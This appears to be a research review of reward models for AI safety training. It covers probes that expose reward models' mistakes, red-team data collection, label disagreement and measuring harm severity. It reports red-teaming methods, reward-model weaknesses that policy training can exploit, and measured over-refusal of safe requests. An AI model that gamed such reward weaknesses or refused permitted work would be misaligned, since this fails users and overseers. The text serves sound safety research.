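A benchmark contains only the pairs that its designers thought to include. For a more exhaustive test, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models that ranked high on the RewardBench leaderboard. They scored every token (a unit of text, such as a word or part of one) in each model's vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Four of the models started from Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, and six from versions of Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. The researchers repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

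The highest-scoring answers mostly made sense, with "love", "wonder" and "freedom" near the top. In one developer's Gemma-based model, the lowest-scoring answers were words for violence, slurs and profanity. In the same developer's Llama-based model, they were mostly fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues see signs of harmlessness training in the Gemma-based model's lowest scores and of helpfulness training in the Llama-based model's. A reward model therefore doesn't necessarily give its lowest scores to the things people find worst.

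The researchers also compared the scores with lists of words that human experts had rated by how positive or negative they are. More positive words scored higher, but the scores changed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern for "greatest" and nine for "best".

Reward models may still be able to distinguish degrees of badness. When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher, and on average the scores became more sensitive to differences among them, although only five of the ten models showed this. A simple interpretation is that reward models distinguish more finely among plausible answers than among implausible ones. "Sadness" and "murder" are both poor answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a person might not bother to rank them. This could be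 a problem for safety training, because a harmful output is usually a poor answer to its prompt and so may fall where scores are least sensitive.

Many tokens also scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Some of this is reasonable, since a scrap of code answers neither question. But it means a developer can't get a ranking of the worst outputs by reversing a reward model's ranking of the best ones.

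Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. The data contained about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users, covering roughly 7,500 items. They scored these items as possible answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

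Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. Across all items, the average τ between reward models and people was 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Among the 100 items people ranked highest, τ was 0.19, or about 60% of pairs. Among the 100 they ranked lowest, it was 0.08, or about 54%, barely better than chance. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it considerably higher.

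The gap in agreement between the top and bottom of the human ranking is the most direct evidence that reward models agree with people less about the worst things than about the best, but it is weak evidence. The website's users are volunteers who don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not. Ranking Wikipedia topics is also very different from judging a model's response to a dangerous request. Finally, one item appeared in 3,195 comparisons and others in only 6. If the human ranking is noisier near the bottom, agreement there would be lower even with a perfect reward model.

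Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators for the better response, as is usual, may make reward models less sensitive to bad outputs. They cite psychological research in which people pay more attention to merits when choosing an option and to faults when rejecting one. They didn't test this by training reward models on answers to both that question and one asking for the worse response. Both questions rank the pair, so the wording could matter only by changing which response people rank higher or which outputs they see next. Some preference data also come from a different question, including Bai and colleagues' red-teaming comparisons.

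### Low scores for the names of groups

Reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words that aren't harmful. On EloEverything, people ranked "Black people" about 200th of roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the one-word test, a Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31 as an answer for the greatest thing ever, lower than the −10.68 it gave "raping".

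A search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, using one Gemma-based model, found "Jews" among the lowest for both the "greatest" and the "worst" thing ever. A reward model that treated the group as bad should have scored the word highly as an answer to "worst". Low scores on both prompts fit better with a penalty for mentioning the group at all.

Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in abusive responses that annotators reject, a reward model can learn to penalise the name along with the abuse. Hate speech detectors have made the same mistake with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". The explanation is plausible, but poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to check.

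If this explanation is correct, the error comes from judgments on harmful outputs, and collecting more of the same judgments could make it worse. The reward model would also need comparisons in which people preferred a response that mentioned the group, such as an accurate answer about its history.

One-word answers may exaggerate the problem, because they remove the context that distinguishes an insult from a neutral mention. Christian and colleagues also did not measure how these scores affect a policy during training, when its outputs depend partly on the starting model and the KL penalty. But a policy can raise its reward by avoiding any word that lowers the score, so a penalty on a group's name could make a model less likely to discuss that group.

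### Finding the mistakes and retraining

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still fail when the same content appears in a different form. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests how well reward models perform when their inputs change in ways that could occur in real use. It found high risks of failure in nearly all the models it tested on the safety items of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 items exposed far more of these failures.

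Pathmanathan and Huang looked for such failures automatically and used them to repair the reward model. Their method, REFORM, searches for good responses that score below a rejected one and bad responses that score above a preferred one. The reward model's scores guide the search, so nobody has to guess in advance what kinds of mistakes the model makes. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the altered responses were still good or bad.

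Simpler methods, such as making random changes to the text, could already find bad responses that the reward model overrated. This is a safety concern because policy training exploits such responses. The simpler methods mostly failed to find good responses that the reward model underrated, and the guided search helped most with those.

To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs that it ordered correctly with the most confidence and searched for altered versions that it got wrong. They added these to the training data with the correct labels, enlarging it by about 10%. They tested the retrained model on responses with extra padding, or with harmful words misspelt, repeated or put in capitals. On average, these changes reduced its accuracy less than the original model's, although it did slightly worse with capitals.

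The repair lowered accuracy on unaltered text only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test examples from each dataset, those differences amount to about three pairs and nine pairs, and could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the repaired model resists every kind of rewording, since no search can generate every possible failure.

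REFORM reduces the need for new human labels, but it still depends on existing ones. To find bad responses that score well, it uses a model trained on people's existing safety judgments to write bad responses. This applies those judgments to new wordings but doesn't reveal kinds of harm that the original annotators never considered.

*ARES* (2026) reports a larger improvement from a method that red-teams a policy and its reward model together, then repairs both. On DoNotAnswer, a difficult part of RewardBench's safety section, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its accuracy on ordinary chat and reasoning changed by less than 0.5%. At least on this kind of test, a developer can correct many of a reward model's mistakes about harm without making it much worse at chat or reasoning.

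### Too few labels, inherited bias or ambiguous judgments?

Reward models could misjudge harmful outputs because they were trained on too few labelled examples, because they inherit a bias from the language model they started as, or because the human judgments are ambiguous. More labels would help with the first problem, but they wouldn't necessarily remove an inherited bias, and they can't make people agree.

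The evidence for a shortage of labels is strong. Bai and colleagues kept the total number of comparisons the same and found that including harmlessness comparisons raised accuracy from below chance to a good level. The type of data matters in recent models too. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference data. One was particularly helpful for safety and the other for factuality, and combining them gave the best average.

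More data of the same type helps much less. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for helpfulness in which doubling the number of comparisons raises accuracy by only about one percentage point. The targeted repair in *ARES* raised accuracy on its hardest safety test by 16 points. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that a developer gains more from judgments on outputs the reward model gets wrong than from a larger random sample.

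Even a handful of harmful examples can be useful. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful prompts by measuring how much a language model's internal activity on a prompt differed from its usual activity on helpful prompts. With no harmful examples, the best version gave a random harmful prompt a higher warning score than a random helpful one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to about 94%. A model with only 13 million parameters reached 86% with the same ten examples, slightly better than the 52-billion-parameter model's best result without any. The experiment tested how well the method detects harmful requests, which is easier than ranking harmful responses. The harmful examples also came from the same source as the test prompts, so ten might not be enough for an unfamiliar kind of harm.

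There is also good evidence that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on 54 versions of the "greatest" and "worst" questions. On the positive questions, models based on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, before any preference training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models from both language models on identical preference data.

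This shows that preference data don't fully overwrite what a language model has already learned, but not that the inherited preferences cause mistakes about harm, because neither success nor friendship is a wrong answer. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found an inherited effect that looks more like an error. Many reward models gave higher scores to more common words, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. For the "worst" prompt, this held in eight of the ten models. They suspect that the language model's tendency to predict common words affects the scores.

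A reward model may also get some knowledge of harm from the language model it is built from. Malik and colleagues found that abilities a language model gains in its later training seem to carry over to the reward model. If that training included refusing dangerous requests, the reward model could do well on safety without any harmful outputs in its own preference data, but only because the starting model's developer had already supplied the knowledge of harm.

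The evidence on ambiguous human judgments is the most limited. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its annotators agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, so much of the reward model's apparent error on those pairs could reflect disagreement between people. But the sample mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unrepresentative because the reward model's accuracy on it was several percent lower than on the full test set.

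The 63% accuracy that Pathmanathan and Huang measured on Anthropic's data is close to that rate of agreement, so their reward model might have been near the limit of what anyone could predict. But the two figures come from different samples, and the match could be a coincidence. To find out, a developer would need several people to judge each pair of harmful outputs independently. The developer could then attribute errors to the reward model on pairs where everyone agreed, though errors on the other pairs could come from the labels.

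## How are judgments on harmful outputs collected?

A developer needs harmful outputs before annotators can judge them. Someone decides what counts as harm, a person or program writes prompts that invite it, and a model answers them. Annotators then judge the answers, and the developer checks the labels and usually mixes them with ordinary comparisons about helpfulness. Each of these steps affects what a reward model can learn.

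Three public datasets document the process in detail. Anthropic released the first in 2022. Bai and colleagues report that its base set has 42,000 red-team comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. Researchers at Peking University then released the other two, described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses Anthropic's dataset to train models, along with 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

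| | Anthropic's red-team data | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Annotators, during live conversations | Mostly Anthropic's annotators, whose opening questions it reuses | Language models wrote 77.6% |
| What produced the outputs | Mainly language models with 52 billion parameters | Alpaca-7B, a small open model | Three small Alpaca models |
| Who judged them | US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and freelancers from Upwork | More than 70 crowdworkers | About 28 full-time workers, with suggestions from GPT-4 |
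| What they had to decide | Which of two replies is more harmful | Whether each answer is safe, which of 14 harms it involves, and how the answers rank on harm and on helpfulness | The same with 19 harms, plus a severity grade and one overall preference |
| Size | 42,000 comparisons, and 2,000 more in a later batch | 333,963 safety labels, and 361,903 comparisons for each ranking | 265,000 labelled answers and 166,800 preference records |

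### Deciding what counts as harmful

Anthropic gave its annotators no definition of harm. Bai and colleagues wanted varied data, and hoped that the crowd's intuitions would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. According to an Anthropic memo, the topics annotators tried included racist language, identity theft, drug smuggling, animal abuse and harmful health information. A companion paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), released 38,961 red-team attacks and found harms ranging from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical outputs.

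Because they had no definition, annotators also wrote prompts that could hardly lead to harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's data and found that some annotators had asked about violent crimes, while others had asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The records have no severity grades, so training gives both kinds of prompt the same weight.

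Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80% of the data.

The Peking University teams listed their categories in advance. BeaverTails has 14, and PKU-SafeRLHF has 19, including copyright infringement and environmental damage, which BeaverTails lacks. With a list, researchers can see which harms have few examples, as Ji, Liu and colleagues did for child abuse and animal abuse. But longer lists have more overlaps. Ji, Hong and colleagues found that annotators often labeled the same answers as both "economic crime" and "white-collar crime", and that it was hard to make categories both fine-grained and distinct.

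Even with a list of harms, someone has to decide whose idea of harm it should reflect. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who work at Microsoft, argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that AI companies rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. They compare this with the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own employees' judgment and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Ji, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails annotators' similar cultural backgrounds could have narrowed the range of preferences recorded.

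### Prompts from people and from models

Anthropic's annotators wrote prompts turn by turn as they talked to the model. Companies have also used outside experts and volunteers. Gillespie and colleagues report that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that over 2,000 volunteers tested leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference that year. Anthropic's annotators produced preference data because they judged the model's replies as well as prompting it; finding a failure doesn't produce such data by itself.

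BeaverTails reused the opening questions of earlier red-team conversations, most of them Anthropic's. This saved people from inventing thousands of harmful requests, but it also meant that the earlier conversations largely determined which subjects the new dataset covered.

Most of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF are synthetic. Ji, Hong and colleagues wrote safety guidelines for each harm category and selected 30 example prompts, and two language models then wrote new prompts at three levels of severity. A developer who has too few prompts about animal abuse can generate more this way. The researchers found that their prompts covered a wider range than those in BeaverTails, but they didn't show that the prompts resemble what people with harmful aims would ask. Since the models worked from the researchers' categories and examples, the prompts would probably still miss any type of harm that nobody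 on the team had thought of.

Synthetic prompts are also useful later, when the policy learns from a finished reward model and people don't need to judge its outputs. At this stage, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their annotators' conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model. Policies learned about equally efficiently from the two sets.

### Which model should answer?

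A model with good safety training will refuse most red-team prompts, so annotators who compare its outputs will mostly see pairs of refusals and few low-reward outputs. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* tested four types of model at three sizes. Models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as their size increased, while the other types showed no such trend.

Anthropic collected its base set using a model that had not yet had any RLHF. The model had only been trained to imitate how a language model behaves after reading examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. Later, Anthropic collected 22,000 comparisons of outputs from RLHF policies, which it updated about once a week, but all of these comparisons concerned helpfulness. Annotators therefore judged the outputs that RLHF was making more common when they asked for ordinary help, but not when they were red-teaming,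 so the harmlessness data mostly consist of an earlier model's failures.

The Peking University teams used Alpaca models, versions of Meta's Llama trained to follow instructions. It was easy to get harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, and 55% of the safety labels in BeaverTails are "unsafe". But a small model from 2023 probably writes a vague and clumsy robbery plan. A reward model trained only on clumsy plans may not detect a competent one, which is the problem of unfamiliar styles that Fluri and colleagues describe.

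For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers also tried to make the answers to each prompt differ. They sampled ten candidates for the second answer, kept the three least similar to the first, and removed garbled text. This may matter little for larger reward models. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on several preference datasets, using either dissimilar response pairs or the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

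These three datasets contain only text, but BeaverTails-V (2025) also includes images. According to *SGM* (2025), it pairs images with questions and answers, and has separate human preferences for helpfulness and safety across nine broad categories of harm. *SGM* reuses images from the least safe BeaverTails-V examples in its own dataset, but with newly generated harmful responses.

### Choosing the worse reply

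Each of Anthropic's red-team conversations continued from the reply the annotator judged more harmful. Suppose the model's first two replies are a refusal to help with the bank robbery and a list of things to find out about the branch. The annotator chooses the list and asks what to do next. The model now appears to have agreed to help, so both of its next replies may well add to the plan. A typical conversation had about four comparisons, and in many of them the annotator was probably choosing between two harmful replies.

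Bai and colleagues designed it this way because they also wanted to study how far users could push the model. The data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but, after the first turn, rarely included a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator".

In the audit, Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the 42,000 replies marked as the harmless choice in the data. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. Only one person classified each reply, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a great many replies would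 have to be misclassified for most of them to be acceptable.

These labels can still be correct, and comparing two harmful replies helps to rank them. The labels cause problems when a developer trains a model to imitate the preferred replies, which is the first step in a common recipe for direct preference optimisation. Many of the preferred replies in Anthropic's red-team data are harmful or make no sense.

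Anthropic's policies had a different problem, because they learned from a reward model instead of copying the replies. Many of the early ones gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they might recommend therapy if a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the policies for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness. To get a very good harmlessness score, a policy probably only had to recognise harmful requests and give a reply like "I can't answer that". Helpfulness is harder to learn. By the end of training, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where there were few examples to guide it, while its helpfulness scores were still well within their range.

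They partly fixed this by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also advised others who want to train harmless models to have annotators mostly choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction.

In early versions of their experiment, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply. Some annotators found this confusing, and it often led to errors. Bai and colleagues proposed clearer instructions. Another solution is to separate the two tasks, as the Peking University teams did by giving annotators finished questions and answers to judge.

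### Separate labels for harm and helpfulness

When annotators give a single preference between a more useful answer and a safer one, each has to decide how much usefulness can make up for the harm, without recording how they decided. The BeaverTails annotators therefore judged harm and helpfulness separately. For example, detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high on helpfulness and very low on harmlessness.

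The annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. They judged each answer together with its question, so a good refusal of a dangerous request counted as safe. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for harm and once for helpfulness. In the harm ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

Ji, Liu and colleagues used the harm rankings and the safety labels to train a cost model, a reward model that gives higher scores to more harmful outputs. Its loss includes the usual Bradley–Terry term for each comparison, plus a term for each output's safety label. If C is the output's score, and s is +1 for an unsafe output and −1 for a safe one, the extra term is

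ln(1 + e^(−s·C))

An output with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if its label is "unsafe" and 2.13 if its label is "safe", so training pushes the scores of unsafe outputs above zero and those of safe outputs below it. The labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas comparisons alone would leave it arbitrary. This boundary is the same for every prompt, so the scores of a robbery plan and a poisoning plan share a reference point. On held-out data, the cost model put 95.6% of outputs on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.4% of pairs correctly by harmfulness.

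The policy then maximises its helpfulness score minus λ times its cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above zero and falls while it is below, so the penalty is strongest when the policy produces harmful outputs.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on separate labels beat the original Alpaca-7B 86% of the time on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness. A model trained on a single mixed preference beat it 65% and 69% of the time. Ji, Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison with three models, and separate labels gave better results on both measures for all three, although for one model the gain in harmlessness was only 0.4 percentage points. In both studies, the models also differed in training method, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

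Another experiment by Ji, Liu and colleagues suggests that annotators' rankings of harmful outputs contained useful information that their labels lacked. They replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, trained on labels without rankings. The better of two versions beat the original model on harmlessness 64.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the cost model. Combining 14 scores may have caused some of the difference, so the evidence would be stronger if they had also tested a single classifier trained on the safe and unsafe labels.

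PKU-SafeRLHF adds three grades of severity. Minor harm is legal, affects few people, and requires only ordinary personal measures to deal with. Moderate harm may break the law or even kill someone, and requires help from the authorities or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Under these definitions, the bank robbery plan and a plan to poison one relative would probably both be moderate. Annotators still have to rank answers that share a grade, but they compare only answers to the same prompt, so the data wouldn't show which of those plans is worse.

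The researchers trained a classifier on these grades. It was good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, but it often misjudged how severe the unsafe ones were. It gave the correct grade to 85% of moderate cases, 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones.

### Checking the labels

Bai and colleagues selected annotators by reading samples of their conversations, not by how often they agreed with anyone. They conjectured that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also have good judgment. For BeaverTails, an average of 3.3 people labelled each answer in the larger version of the dataset. A separate team checked samples of the work and eventually became the project's main bottleneck.

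For PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 suggested labels and explained them, and annotators made the final decision. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of each batch, and the batch went back to the annotators if fewer than 80% of those labels passed. After that, human inspectors checked 10% of the data and researchers checked another 5–10%, both with a pass mark of about 85%.

Ji, Hong and colleagues report that combining human and AI annotation made the labels much more consistent. But some of that consistency may come from annotators deferring to GPT-4. An annotator who accepted all of its suggestions would probably also pass GPT-4's inspection, so only the later human checks would be likely to catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes regularly.

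### How many judgments does a reward model need?

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasing shares of each dataset. A reward model needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF to reach 95% of its final accuracy, but only 10–25% of Anthropic's data (including the helpfulness comparisons). Each doubling of the PKU-SafeRLHF data raised accuracy by an average of 2.4–4.7%, more than for any other dataset they tested. They conclude that PKU-SafeRLHF contains relatively little redundant data.

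Reward models needed similar numbers of comparisons from the two datasets, even though the percentages differ. Shen and colleagues used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 comparisons, so half is 15,000. Anthropic's dataset has about 160,000, so 10–25% is 16,000–40,000. Shen and colleagues argue that size can't explain their result, because reward models needed a smaller share of another dataset about as small as PKU-SafeRLHF. That supports their view that the content matters, but it doesn't mean reward models can learn the same amount from fewer of Anthropic's judgments.

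The 95% threshold is also easier to reach when the final accuracy is low, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that ends at 65% accuracy reaches the threshold at about 62%, after 78% of its improvement over guessing. One that ends at 85% reaches it at about 81%, after 88% of its improvement.

The type of data seems to matter more than the amount. On the safety section of RewardBench, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF produced a better reward model than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Only about a quarter of Anthropic's data concerns harm, but that is still more than 30,000 comparisons. One reason may be that the test depends heavily on recognising refusals, and the audit found few proper refusals in Anthropic's red-team data.

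There is no single number of comparisons at which a reward model has enough data. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons. These results suggest that the first 15,000–40,000 comparisons provide most of the improvement in a small reward model's average accuracy on familiar material. But a dataset of that size may have very few examples of a rare harm, and a model can misjudge those while its average accuracy stays high.

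### Refusing safe requests

Over-refusal is when a model refuses requests it could safely answer. Chehbouni and colleagues measured how much of it Anthropic's dataset causes. They used direct preference optimisation to train three older models, chosen because they had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness data alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset without any prompts that contained one of 50 words for groups of people, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that may sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

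| Refusals of safe requests / unsafe requests | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Without prompts naming groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The red-team data taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. We shouldn't take their refusal rates as estimates for current assistants, which are far larger and trained differently. Larger reward models handled mixed data better in Anthropic's experiments, so results from these small models may exaggerate the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They noticed that many of the replies were apologies for not understanding the question, as one would expect if the models had learned from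 the failed replies in the data.

The models refused safe requests about some groups much more often than others. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team prompts, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness data. This fits Christian and colleagues' explanation of why reward models assign low scores to the names of some minorities.

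Removing the prompts that named groups lowered refusals of safe requests for almost every group tested. But on XSTest overall, it didn't make the models better at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. With GPT-2, refusals of safe requests fell by 11 percentage points and refusals of unsafe requests by 12. With Pythia, refusals of safe requests rose slightly while refusals of unsafe ones fell. Deleting data removes the misleading association with a group's name, but it also removes some of the evidence of what real abuse looks like.

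Chehbouni and colleagues dispute the common view that safety requires over-refusal. About half of the 100 papers they surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and they argue that researchers often treat it as inevitable when poor data or oversimplified goals could be responsible. Some conflict is unavoidable, because no answer to a request for help with a murder is both fully helpful and harmless. But refusing a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group does not make anyone safer.

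Under the PKU-SafeRLHF instructions, annotators judging helpfulness had to prefer a refusal that explains the danger and gives safety advice over one that only says "Sorry, I can't help you". A reward model can learn from such pairs what a good refusal looks like, which Anthropic's red-team data rarely showed. To learn when not to refuse, it also needs comparisons in which a safe request sounds dangerous and people prefer the reply that answers it.

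## Do people agree about which outputs are worst?

People who agree that two outputs are harmful can still disagree about which is worse, such as the bank robbery plan or a plan to poison a relative. The BeaverTails annotators disagreed much more about severity than about whether an output was harmful at all. Ji, Liu and colleagues report 81.7% agreement on whether an answer was safe or unsafe, but only 60.9% on which of two answers was more harmful. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement on either question.

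Even the 60.9% agreement rate may overstate how much annotators agreed about severity. Annotators saw each answer's safety label while ranking and had to put safe answers first, so they should have rarely disagreed on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Agreement on the other pairs was presumably lower.

Some of this disagreement could be ordinary error. Suppose every question has a right answer, and each annotator independently finds it with probability p. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 81.7% would mean that each annotator is right about 90% of the time, and agreement of 60.9% would mean about 73%. If error explained all the disagreement, a developer could get more accurate answers by asking more people. Even if each annotator were right only 73% of the time, a majority of 11 would be right about 95%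 of the time. But if annotators disagree because they care about different things, asking more of them would only give a more precise measure of how divided they are. We can't tell from the agreement figures which explanation is right.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects. The sample mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, so the figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement concerned harm.

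People can also disagree because they are following different rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter written policy to answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and some of the labels changed. Most of the relabelled answers were borderline cases that stated potentially dangerous facts in a neutral way. The original annotators had judged whether the answer neutralised the risk in the question, while the new labels depended on whether the answer could enable harm, so each label could be correct under its own rule.

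In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark covering several languages and cultures, three local annotators judge whether each response is safe, unsafe or unclear, and separately rate the severity of any violation on a five-point scale.

### Ways to measure severity

Comparing outputs two at a time is easy for annotators, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 6,000 comments, there are almost 18 million pairs. A graded scale needs only one judgment per comment, but annotators use the scale differently, and their standards can drift. After reading several vicious comments, a person may no longer find a moderately rude one offensive.

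One remedy is to estimate how harsh each annotator is. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) fits a statistical model that gives each comment a hatefulness score and each annotator a harshness score. A 3 from a lenient annotator can then count as much as a 4 from a harsh one. The resulting scores were reliable enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. This adjustment corrects for annotators who are consistently stricter or more lenient, but not for annotators who rank the same comments differently.

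Best-worst scaling gets more out of each comparison. An annotator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the two extremes. Suppose the set contains an insult, some advice on shoplifting, the robbery plan and the poisoning plan. The annotator picks the poisoning plan as the worst and the insult as the least bad. Four items form six pairs, and these two picks settle five of them:

- The poisoning plan is worse than the robbery plan, the shoplifting advice and the insult.
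- The robbery plan and the shoplifting advice are each worse than the insult.

Only the relative ranking of the robbery plan and the shoplifting advice is still unknown. The set can also mix answers to different prompts, so it provides the comparisons that ordinary preference data lack.

An item's score is the share of judgments in which people picked it as the worst minus the share in which they picked it as the least bad. If 48 judgments include an item, and people picked it as the worst 30 times and the least bad 6 times, it scores 0.5. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues used this method in *Ruddit* (2021) to score the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. They put each comment in eight different sets and had six people judge each set. To test whether the scores were consistent, they repeatedly split the judgments in half, scored the comments from each half, and found an average correlation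 of 0.88 between the two sets of scores.

Best-worst scaling can also need fewer annotations than a rating scale. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that three best-worst annotations per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term when people judged how positive or negative words and phrases were. The paper did not test judgments of harm.

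A correlation of 0.88 between two halves of a crowd means that another crowd recruited in the same way would probably produce similar average scores, but individuals may still disagree. All 725 of Hada and colleagues' annotators lived in the United States, and annotators elsewhere might have produced a different ranking that was just as stable. Like pairwise comparisons, best-worst choices can't show how much worse an item is than the others when everybody picks it as the worst.

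### Severity in eight countries

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each respondent read short descriptions of 33 kinds of post, drawn at random from a list of 66. For each kind, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Both answers were magnitude estimates, which means respondents could give any number they liked. They also rated how upsetting the post was on a five-point scale.

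The two methods gave very different estimates of how much worse some kinds of post are than others. On the five-point scale, Americans gave child exploitation imagery an average of 4.68 and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of less than 2. When severity was measured in money, the ratio was almost 15. In every country, severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest kind of post to the worst. In the US, the fitted curve rose by about 3% with each step up the ranking.

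We shouldn't take the factor of 15 literally. To make answers comparable, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each respondent's amounts so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. A person whose lowest fine was $100 and highest was $200 would end up with 0 and 550,000. The five-point question also asked about being upset, which is different from wanting to punish someone. But an average of 4.68 out of 5 leaves little room for higher ratings, so the short scale probably hid differences among the most serious harms.

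No two countries produced the same ranking. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). Harms to vulnerable groups such as children generally ranked near the top, and spam near the bottom. Countries disagreed most about harms in the middle, especially selling marijuana. Part of this pattern follows from how an overall ranking works, since a harm can come first overall only if most countries put it near the top.

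Some disagreements involved content that many people would place among the worst. The rank of sexualised content about minors differed by 45 places between the countries that ranked it highest and lowest, and 18 of the 66 kinds of post differed by at least 33 places. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, because there were only about 100 responses per kind of post in each country. Respondents judged one-line descriptions of posts by people, so the survey is indirect evidence about how they would rank a language model's outputs.

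### Many people judging the same conversations

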